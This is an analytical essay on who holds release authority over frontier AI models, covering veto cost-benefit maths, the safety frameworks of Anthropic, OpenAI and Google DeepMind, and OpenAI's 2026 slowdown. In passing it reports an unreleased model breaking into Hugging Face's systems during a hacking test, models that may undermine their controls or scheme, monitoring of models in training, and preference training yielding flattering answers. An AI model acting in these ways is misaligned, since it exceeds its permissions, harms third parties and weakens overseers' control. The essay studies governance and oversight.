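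### When a fallible veto is worth having

A company that gives a safety reviewer a veto will sometimes stop a safe release. Whether the veto is worth having depends on how often that happens and what it costs, compared with the harm the reviewer prevents. Suppose the company would otherwise release every model, and let

- *p* be the chance that a release is unsafe;
- *s* be the share of unsafe releases that the reviewer stops;
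- *f* be the share of safe releases that she wrongly stops;
- *L* be the loss from an unsafe release;
- *D* be the cost of a wrongful delay.

On average, the veto saves *psL* per release and costs (1 − *p*)*fD*. It pays if *psL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fD*, or equivalently if

*L*/*D* > (*f*/*s*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

A reviewer might catch 60 percent of unsafe releases and wrongly stop 20 percent of safe ones. If 5 percent of releases are unsafe, she would stop 30 of the 50 unsafe releases in every 1,000, along with 190 of the 950 safe ones. Her veto is worthwhile if avoiding 30 losses outweighs causing 190 delays, so *L* must be more than about 6.3 times *D*. It may therefore be worthwhile even though 86 percent of the releases she stops are safe.

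The table shows how the answer changes with *p*. The last column is for a company that simply stops every release.

| Chance that a release is unsafe | *L*/*D* needed for this reviewer's veto to pay | *L*/*D* needed for stopping everything to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 66 | 199 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 33,000 | about 100,000 |

If *s* equals *f*, the reviewer stops safe and unsafe releases equally often, and her veto is worthwhile only where stopping every release would be. The company therefore needs some evidence that she can tell safe releases from unsafe ones, but she does not have to be right most of the time.

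Suppose a wrongful delay costs $20 million. At 5 percent, the veto is worth its cost if an unsafe release would cost more than about $127 million. At 0.5 percent, the threshold is about $1.3 billion, which is above the $1 billion in property damage that California's law counts as catastrophic. A safety researcher who believes 5 percent and a manager who believes 0.5 percent could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether she should have a veto when an unsafe release would cost $1 billion.

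Real disagreements about *p* can be far larger. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on Challenger's lessons for AI developers, reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. With the reviewer's error rates above, the loss needed to justify a veto would be about a thousand times as large under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, which showed that the engineers were much closer, but AI developers have no comparable record to settle their own disagreements.

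The disagreement matters less when the reviewer is more accurate. If she wrongly stopped only 1 percent of safe releases, the veto would be worthwhile at a ratio of 0.3 for the researcher and 3.3 for the manager, so both would probably want it. But that accuracy is hard to reach while people still dispute the tests.

Wrongful stops do harm, and developers already try to reduce them in their automated safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In September, Anthropic chose differently for cybersecurity, keeping a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 and accepting that it would block some harmless work. These blocks apply to single requests, where a mistake does much less harm than delaying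 a whole model, but the tradeoff is similar.

The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. A delay costs the company money, while much of the damage from an unsafe release would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would set *L* too low and might reject a veto that the public would want. Better tests would not resolve this, because it is again a dispute about acceptable risk.

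### Being entitled to decide and being right

Referees and judges can bind people without convincing them, because their authority comes from their office and an agreed procedure. If a football referee awards a penalty for something that was not a foul, a goal scored from it still counts, because a match could not finish if players could reopen every call. A court can order a company to pay damages on evidence that honest experts read differently, and the company must pay unless a higher court reverses the order.

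To argue that a judgment about AI cannot bind managers because they can reasonably dispute it is to confuse whether the judgment is open to dispute with who has the authority to decide. Boisjoly told the commission that the decision to launch was wrong, but that he would never deny management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Thiokol's managers had that authority and used it badly, which shows that being entitled to decide does not make anyone more likely to be right. If people can reasonably dispute both the reviewer's judgment and the manager's, the dispute alone is no reason to let the manager's prevail.

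A serious objection is that people stop respecting authority that often looks arbitrary. Football players accept bad calls partly because the rules are written down and most calls are visibly right. At the error rates above, most of a safety reviewer's stops would be wrong. Her successes would also be hard to see, because an unsafe model that was never released looks much like a safe one that was delayed unnecessarily. Managers might start appealing every refusal, and executives might start granting the appeals. Her veto would then be advisory in practice, even if it remained binding under company policy.

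Some of this distrust is already visible outside the companies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold were "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". He agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but asked what kind of higher score would have crossed it. He disagreed with the decision on automated AI research, where Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress. METR, an evaluation group, had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz found the decisions hard to predict even though he thought the company's method led to good ones most of the time. A manager whose release has just been stopped will probably be less patient.

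The objection is more about how long a veto would last than whether a company could grant one. A reviewer can earn respect if events sometimes prove her right. In cybersecurity, that may happen within months, when a later test or a real attack shows what models can do. But a reviewer who stops a model because she suspects misalignment may never find out whether she was right. She would rely most on her formal right to decide in misalignment cases, where she would have the fewest chances to show that she deserved it.

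## What AI safety staff can decide today

At the leading AI developers, safety staff mostly advise on releases and executives decide. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because its chief executive shares the final decision with an official responsible for its safety framework. OpenAI's leadership may reject its safety group's recommendations or decide without them.

### Formal decision rights

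The table compares the rights that developers have put in writing. The Anthropic column is based on version 3.4 of its framework, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The OpenAI column is based on the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Google DeepMind column is based on the framework it published in 2025. Neither Mistral AI nor Zhipu AI had published its promised framework by December 2025.

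Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the company's framework. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, helps choose the company's directors.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Mistral AI and Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust | Leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The company | Not published |
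| Who decides? | The chief executive and the officer together, plus the board and the trust if the case leans on competitors' risks | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An internal governance body | Not published |
| Who can override? | Not stated | The board | Not stated | Not published |
| Who controls the budget? | The officer oversees whether resources are sufficient, but Anthropic does not state who sets them | Leadership | Not stated | Not published |
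| To whom does the safety lead report? | Not stated | Not stated, but leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair | Not stated | Not published |

The last two rows contain few full answers, although NASA treated both questions as essential in 2005. At NASA, a warrant holder was not allowed to take money from the program she judged or report to its manager. An outsider cannot check either condition at these companies.

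An AI safety team's budget includes computing power as well as salaries. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. An executive could therefore weaken a safety team by giving it fewer chips, without changing its title or staff.

### Anthropic's two signatures

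Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic describes the procedure in four steps.

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans to develop or release models that follow from it.
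4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the other two have made it. The officer's other duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions and checking major contracts against the policy.

Suppose the gas-tank engineer and the project manager both had to sign before anyone could fill the tank to 230 bar. The engineer could keep the limit at 200 by refusing to sign. On a plain reading, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the same power, because neither the officer nor the chief executive can make a joint determination alone. But Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can promptly replace an officer who refuses to agree, the officer has much less power to block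 a decision.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Suppose a rival sells a model that gives hackers as much help as Anthropic's new one would. Anthropic could argue that releasing its model would change little, but the chief executive and the officer could not accept that argument on their own authority.

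An extra check makes sense here, because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument tempting and can nearly always point to a rival's release to support it. However, someone has to decide when the argument plays a "major" role. The officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so a determined officer could probably send a doubtful case to the board, but a less determined one could help the chief executive write a report that relied on the model's safeguards and mentioned competitors only in passing.

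OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require its board to approve the change.

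The Responsible Scaling Officer also helps write the rules, as holders of technical authority do at NASA, but at Anthropic so does the chief executive, who is responsible for the business. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer, similar to a design margin, between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company found in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It had also finished a round of tests three days late.

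The new version of the policy dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for both changes. It thought the science wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer, and that a three-month cycle had led to rushed testing. It also disclosed the lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. Still, an engineer outside the project could have held Anthropic to the old rule while it argued for a new one.

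Other employees can object to a release but can't stop it. They may anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on such reports. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, so executives would struggle to hide a weak argument from everyone who could recognize it. The trust can also request an external review.

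### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group first receives the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group receives a second report, on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, request more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones.

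All these recommendations go to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group itself approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm and decides, when it is unclear, whether the framework covers a model. In the gas-tank example, the group could decide that the tank came under the safety rules and ask for another burst test, but could not decide how full to fill the tank.

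OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group's participation. The group therefore cannot "filibuster" a release by refusing to give an opinion. By contrast, the safety group that the RAND-backed task force proposed for the Shuttle could have stopped a launch by withholding its key.

Leadership appoints the members and the chair, and members serve one-year terms. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, serves for at least eight years. A member who wants to be reappointed has some reason to avoid disagreeing with leadership. The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is reasonable, but leadership has no matching instruction to follow the recommendations where possible.

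The board oversees leadership and may reverse its decisions or require a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's place became clearer in 2026, but its published powers over releases did not change much. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. Under this framework, the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and receives material updates to the framework "for oversight". OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 rules for who decides on a release, so leadership still decides and the board may still reverse the decision. The company's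 later reorganizations changed some safety teams, but the 2025 rules had not given those teams the final decision on releases.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is stronger in one respect. Under its 2025 framework, a governance body must approve the safety case as adequate, not just make a recommendation, before a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds becomes generally available. The company gives its AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body, but the framework does not specify whether safety experts or product executives hold the deciding votes.

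### Twelve frameworks on paper

These gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each framework received a percentage for how fully its text met each criterion, and overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

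The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0 percent, which means at least seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

The study scored companies on what their frameworks say rather than what they do. A company would score zero if its framework left out a risk officer who regularly stopped releases, and it could score well by describing an officer who was ignored in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI's second framework in May, so they may now be too low for some companies.

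Binding authority depends on written rules. A safety lead may have great influence because the chief executive trusts her, but a new chief executive could end that influence without changing any rule. If nobody has written down who may overrule her, she also can't show that someone did so improperly.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The best recent example of a developer stopping its own work began with two separate events. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Then, in early August, OpenAI tested a different model, Astra, and could no longer rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

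OpenAI then stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time, though people sometimes describe this as a single pause. The table combines OpenAI's statements. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Work that OpenAI stopped or delayed | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | A limited way to execute code returned fairly quickly, and staff reviewed the other work case by case |
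| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training for Astra | For two weeks after the breach | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra work that fell below the new security requirements | From about August 7 | Some resumed, but a significant number of tasks were still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Still on hold on August 18 | OpenAI restarted it on August 28 |
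| Parts of Astra's development and release | "Several weeks" | OpenAI released Astra on September 3 |

OpenAI accepted what it described as "great cost and delays to frontier research" before it had settled what Astra could do. It did not confirm that Astra was Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

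The method resembled the Navy's depth limits after the loss of Thresher. OpenAI restricted the work first, wrote stricter requirements while the restriction was in place, and let each task resume once it met those requirements. OpenAI could therefore stop work without a finished standard, which supports the weak conclusion of the argument about AI.

OpenAI's 2025 framework already included a strict rule that if a model reaches the Critical level, the company should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained detailed examples only for the level below, High. In August, OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new requirements and continued the rest.

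It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. A strict reader could say that all development of Astra should have stopped on August 7, because the Critical standard did not yet exist and OpenAI had written that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. A more lenient reader could reply that being unable to rule out a level is different from reaching it, and that OpenAI had specified stronger requirements by the time it confirmed the level on September 1. At NASA, the owner of the requirement would have chosen between these readings, but at OpenAI nobody outside the ordinary chain of command clearly had that job.

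OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way, and that most of the document dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI assessed Astra against the thresholds in the old version.

### Who decided

OpenAI did not name who ordered the slowdown. In its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, it wrote that "we" had reached conclusions, paused training and restarted it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, describes Astra's safeguards without identifying who judged them sufficient. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters on August 18 about the urgency of the work, but Axios did not report that he had made the decision.

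If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and leadership made the decision. The group may have pressed reluctant executives to stop, or the executives may have already wanted to because one of their models had just broken into another company. OpenAI's announcements fit both explanations, which have very different implications for the authority of safety staff.

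OpenAI's slowdown is good evidence that a frontier developer will stop expensive work on uncertain evidence, but weak evidence that its safety staff can force it to. The strength of a veto can be judged only when its holder and the executive disagree, and OpenAI described no disagreement. Similarly, if the gas-tank manager decided to fill his tank to only 150 bar after a nearby tank burst, he would be using good judgment, but we would not learn whether the engineer could have made him do it.

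OpenAI was more specific about smaller decisions. Its new monitoring system watches models during training and testing, and sends its most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A researcher who thinks the alert is probably false is still expected to pause unless he can show that it is in time.

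OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, run before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent. These gates are closer to ordinary engineering practice than the decision to release the model is. They apply to one run or one internal use at a time, and a mistaken stop may delay work by hours instead of months. Executives can therefore probably delegate these decisions more easily.

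### Choosing the person with the veto

A chief executive will choose a safety officer more carefully if the officer can stop a release. Management might tolerate an outspoken researcher as an adviser, because it can ignore her when she seems too cautious. If the same post carries a veto, the chief executive may prefer someone agreeable, so giving the safety officer more power could lead the company to appoint a less demanding one.

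Suppose a strict candidate would object to 60 percent of unsafe releases and an agreeable one to 20 percent. If the role carries no veto, the company appoints the strict candidate and follows her advice half the time, so she prevents 30 percent of unsafe releases. If the role carries a veto, the company appoints the agreeable candidate, who prevents 20 percent. In this example, the veto helps only if management would have followed the strict candidate's advice less than a third of the time.

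The figures are invented, but the effect is plausible, and rules about decision rights do not remove it. It may also take years to appear. The first holder of a new veto may be a respected critic the company appoints to show it is serious, and her successor may be someone the product teams find easier to work with.

But executives also have reasons to choose agreeable advisers. An adviser's written warning can embarrass a company if it becomes public, especially after an accident. OpenAI's leadership already appoints every member of an advisory group that has no veto. Withholding a veto may weaken executives' incentive to choose someone compliant, but they still choose the person who is supposed to restrain them.

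A company could address the problem more directly by having its board appoint the officer for a fixed term and dismiss her only for stated reasons. Anthropic's trust already has to approve the company's external reviewers, so giving it a similar role in choosing the Responsible Scaling Officer would be a modest change. But long terms also protect an officer who turns out to be timid or wrong.

A veto also makes its holder answerable in a way that advice does not. An officer who had to sign off on a release that goes badly can't say the decision was never hers, as an adviser who stayed quiet could. This gives the officer a personal reason to read the evidence carefully, though it won't make an agreeable person brave.

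The objection is therefore a good reason not to create a veto whose holder the chief executive can choose and dismiss, but a much weaker reason to keep safety staff in a purely advisory role.

### Which roles are binding

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not hold binding authority over releases, and the company's leadership can release a model without hearing from the group. A NASA engineer's superiors can overrule her too, but a NASA project that needs a waiver has to wait for an answer.

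OpenAI's chief executive holds binding authority, since only the board may reverse the decision. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's products and revenue, so OpenAI has the same arrangement as the Shuttle program before 2003, only one level higher. The board's power is also binding, but its members are not safety staff. The same is true of Anthropic's board and trust when a case relies on competitors' risks.

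Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the only safety official in the table who appears to meet the definition. The chief executive needs the officer's agreement, and removing that requirement would take a policy change that the board must approve and Anthropic must record in a public change log. That is a named, recorded and higher-level route. The officer's authority is less secure than a warrant holder's was, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and does not publish the officer's reporting line or any protection against dismissal. The officer's authority may bind every manager in the company except the chief executive.

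Google DeepMind's governance body may also qualify, since a release needs its approval, but the company has not said who can overrule it. The OpenAI staff who respond to urgent alerts can stop a training run on suspicion alone, which few safety officials in any industry can do, but OpenAI has likewise not said who may order them to restart it.

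## Whether safety experts can be independent of product teams

A right to refuse has little effect if the person who holds it would never use it. The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that safety staff can't judge product teams independently because they share those teams' training, tools and interests. This is about half right. Safety experts do have to know much of what the product team knows, but they don't have to report to the same executive or own the same shares.

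### Four kinds of independence

If the gas-tank engineer and her project manager studied at the same university and calculate stress with the same software, she may make the same mistake he does. He may also be able to dismiss her and cut her test budget, and both of them may get a bonus if the rocket flies on time. Hiring an engineer from another university would not solve these separate problems.

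| Kind of independence | What the reviewer has | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A boss who is not responsible for the product | The product's manager overrules, reassigns or dismisses her |
| Money | A budget that the product team does not control | She has too few staff, tests or computers |
| Knowledge | Her own data, tools and methods | She sees only what the product team shows her, or repeats its mistakes |
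| Personal interest | A career and savings that do not depend on the release | She pays for saying no |

A team can have one kind of independence and lack another. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to oversee NASA's safety work from outside its management. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, few NASA employees had served on the panel in recent years, but most of its support staff were full-time NASA employees. In November 1996, the panel reviewed the contract that was moving most Shuttle work to one company and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. The panel may have looked too early, but reporting separately from NASA's management gave it no special insight into what the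 contract would do.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, had its own leaders and research program but lacked computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power in 2023 and dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. Fortune reported that the team never got the 20 percent.

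People can remain financially dependent on a company after they leave it. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Those who signed could lose most of what they had earned there if they criticized the company. The practice became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, told Kelsey Piper of Vox about it, and OpenAI then dropped it.

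Owning shares can weaken a safety researcher's independence even without such an agreement. If she has $5 million of her employer's stock and her refusal would cut its price by 2 percent, she loses $100,000 by refusing. A NASA engineer who refused a Shuttle waiver did not face this loss, because NASA has no stock.

### Methods that make a model both safer and more useful

Some of the overlap between safety and product teams in AI comes from the work itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This lets them teach a model to do things that nobody could write down as a formula.

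Dean Ball pointed out in his May 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, that the same technique was the key innovation that made ChatGPT a useful consumer product. A model that does what its user intended is less likely to cause accidental harm and is also easier to sell. A researcher who worked on the technique could not sensibly have divided her hours into safety work and product work.

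Safety and customer satisfaction can still conflict when a model is trained on human preferences. People sometimes prefer an answer that flatters them, so this training may produce a model that customers enjoy but a safety researcher distrusts. The researcher would then have to object to a method that her own field invented and that her company's revenue depends on.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique and once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. As a director, he does not answer to the product executives, but he oversees a company whose methods he helped create.

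Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of models, they combined results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on various safety tests, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

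Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. The ranks differ by one place for two of the models, so the squared differences add up to 2. The Spearman rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9.

The study found a correlation of about 0.8 between models' general capability and their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The correlation was similar for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. A developer could therefore report progress on these safety tests when it had only made its models more capable, which the study calls "safetywashing". On other tests, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more about making weapons.

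A safety team that had to raise its company's TruthfulQA score could meet that target by waiting for the product team to build a smarter model, so it would have little reason to slow the product team down.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because users benefit from a model that repeats fewer myths, whichever team deserves the credit. The correlation also does not prove that capability caused the improvement, since companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The figures cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The study is more useful as a warning about judging a safety team by its test scores, which are weak evidence of the team's effect if they would have risen anyway.

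### Access to the models

The Aerospace Corporation could check a rocket with its own staff and laboratories. An outside AI evaluator, however good its methods, needs access from the developer, which owns the unreleased model and usually decides who can see its training data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught an OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

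On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations whose staff would work with its internal materials. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

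These assessors have their own bosses but depend on OpenAI for much of what they can know. Their terms, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out, are mixed:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
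- If OpenAI will not confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought OpenAI's new program fell far short of what the company had promised. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its access, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive report would be better than none, especially if it explained what Apollo could not see. But OpenAI would have influenced the result by limiting access, without asking for any changes to the report.

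Another of the four, Goodfire, analyzes what happens inside models. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favor of Goodfire's independence, but a company that might sell itself to a client still has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

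Few people can do this work, so they often move between organizations that judge each other. In February 2026, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic to lead its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Lilian Weng, who once led OpenAI's safety systems, went to a rival founded by the company's former chief technology officer. Apollo had already helped OpenAI test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, so its staff may now have to look for faults in methods they know well and perhaps improved. Evaluators may also hesitate to embarrass a company they might want to work for. OpenAI apparently sees some risk here, because the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

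### Who paid NASA's safety offices

The best evidence for keeping safety staff separate is about funding. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission asked NASA to create a safety office that would report directly to the Administrator, have authority throughout the agency and be independent of the programs. NASA set up a headquarters office in July 1986. Four years later, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined whether the arrangement worked.

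The GAO concluded that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". NASA had put most of its effort into headquarters, while the safety offices at its field centers got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The GAO worried that this could limit what the offices' managers could do. It also suggested that most of NASA's safety managers believed central funding would make them independent. NASA never introduced central funding, and the Columbia board found the same problems in 2003.

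NASA had this problem before the Shuttle. In the early 1960s, the human space flight program funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. By 1963, the office had disappeared from the organization charts.

The board's own findings fit the auditors' worry, although its account of the GAO review gives no example of a safety manager who kept quiet to protect his budget. Such examples would be hard to find, because people rarely record the warnings they decide not to give. The board had expected safety staff to be deeply involved in the Shuttle's reviews but found that they had mostly been silent. This was probably partly because they depended on the program's money and partly because NASA had cut its technical staff in the 1990s, since people who know less than the program's staff find it hard to contradict them.

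### David Robinson's resignation

The most detailed recent criticism from inside an AI developer is about speed and experience more than money. David Robinson made it in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

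Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this method produces failures by design, and that the failures grow with the power of the systems. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

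According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the essay, Robinson could not recall a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a nuclear reactor. The summary says he also described a failure after the Hugging Face incident, when a monitoring system raised an alert about a model but did not shut it down. Someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for urgent alerts already applied.

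OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and Constantin reports that it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, so he wasn't accusing them of hiding danger to protect their shares.

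His essay is therefore weaker evidence for a separate safety department than it may appear. If nobody at OpenAI has run a dangerous plant, moving the safety team to another executive won't help, because the team will have no more experience than before. Robinson's remedy would add that experience. A nuclear engineer at OpenAI wouldn't have the standards she was used to, but she would still know how to organize work so that a single wrong setting does no great harm. Robinson also concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies, which suggests that he didn't expect another internal reorganization to be enough.

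### Dean Ball's case for integration

Ball defended OpenAI's decision to dissolve Superalignment. He suspected that safety improves when it is part of every team's work, and gave several reasons.

1. A separate safety team becomes an internal watchdog. Engineers come to see it as an opponent, and they and their managers begin to dismiss even its good warnings.
2. A separate team is removed from much of a complex system and has too many things to watch. It can drift into checking compliance and miss the larger danger, as Ball thinks safety teams did before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident.
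3. Safety matters too much to leave to one group. OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, Ball observed, because making AI more capable is the job of the whole company.

He did not want to abolish central oversight, some of which he called essential.

Ball's first reason is plausible, but his main examples, Challenger and Columbia, do not support it well. He wrote that people ignored concerns raised by safety-focused teams before both accidents, partly because the organizations treated safety as a separate box to check. The best-known warnings, however, came from engineers who worked on the hardware, such as Roger Boisjoly on the booster seals and Rodney Rocha on the heat shield. NASA's safety staff were largely silent, and after Challenger the presidential commission described the system as "silent safety". The safety staff were also financially tied to the programs, so the Shuttle accidents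 do not show what happens when a safety team is truly separate.

The same history does support another part of Ball's view. The people closest to the machine noticed the danger but lacked the power to stop the launch or get a photograph. A more distant safety team might not have noticed the danger at all.

A reader of Ball's essay raised a different objection, that Superalignment was a research project and OpenAI had another team that came closer to being a watchdog. Ball had partly conceded this himself. The team OpenAI dissolved was made up of scientists rather than the inspectors his argument was about.

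### OpenAI's reorganization of July 2026

OpenAI made a similar case when it put its safety teams under research in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

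The gas tank shows why this could help. An engineer who attends the first design meeting can ask for thicker walls while the change is still cheap, but one who first sees the finished tank six weeks before delivery can only approve it or cause a crisis. In AI, the damage may also come long before the launch, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Apollo uses this to argue for giving outsiders access earlier, but it supports Chen's argument equally well.

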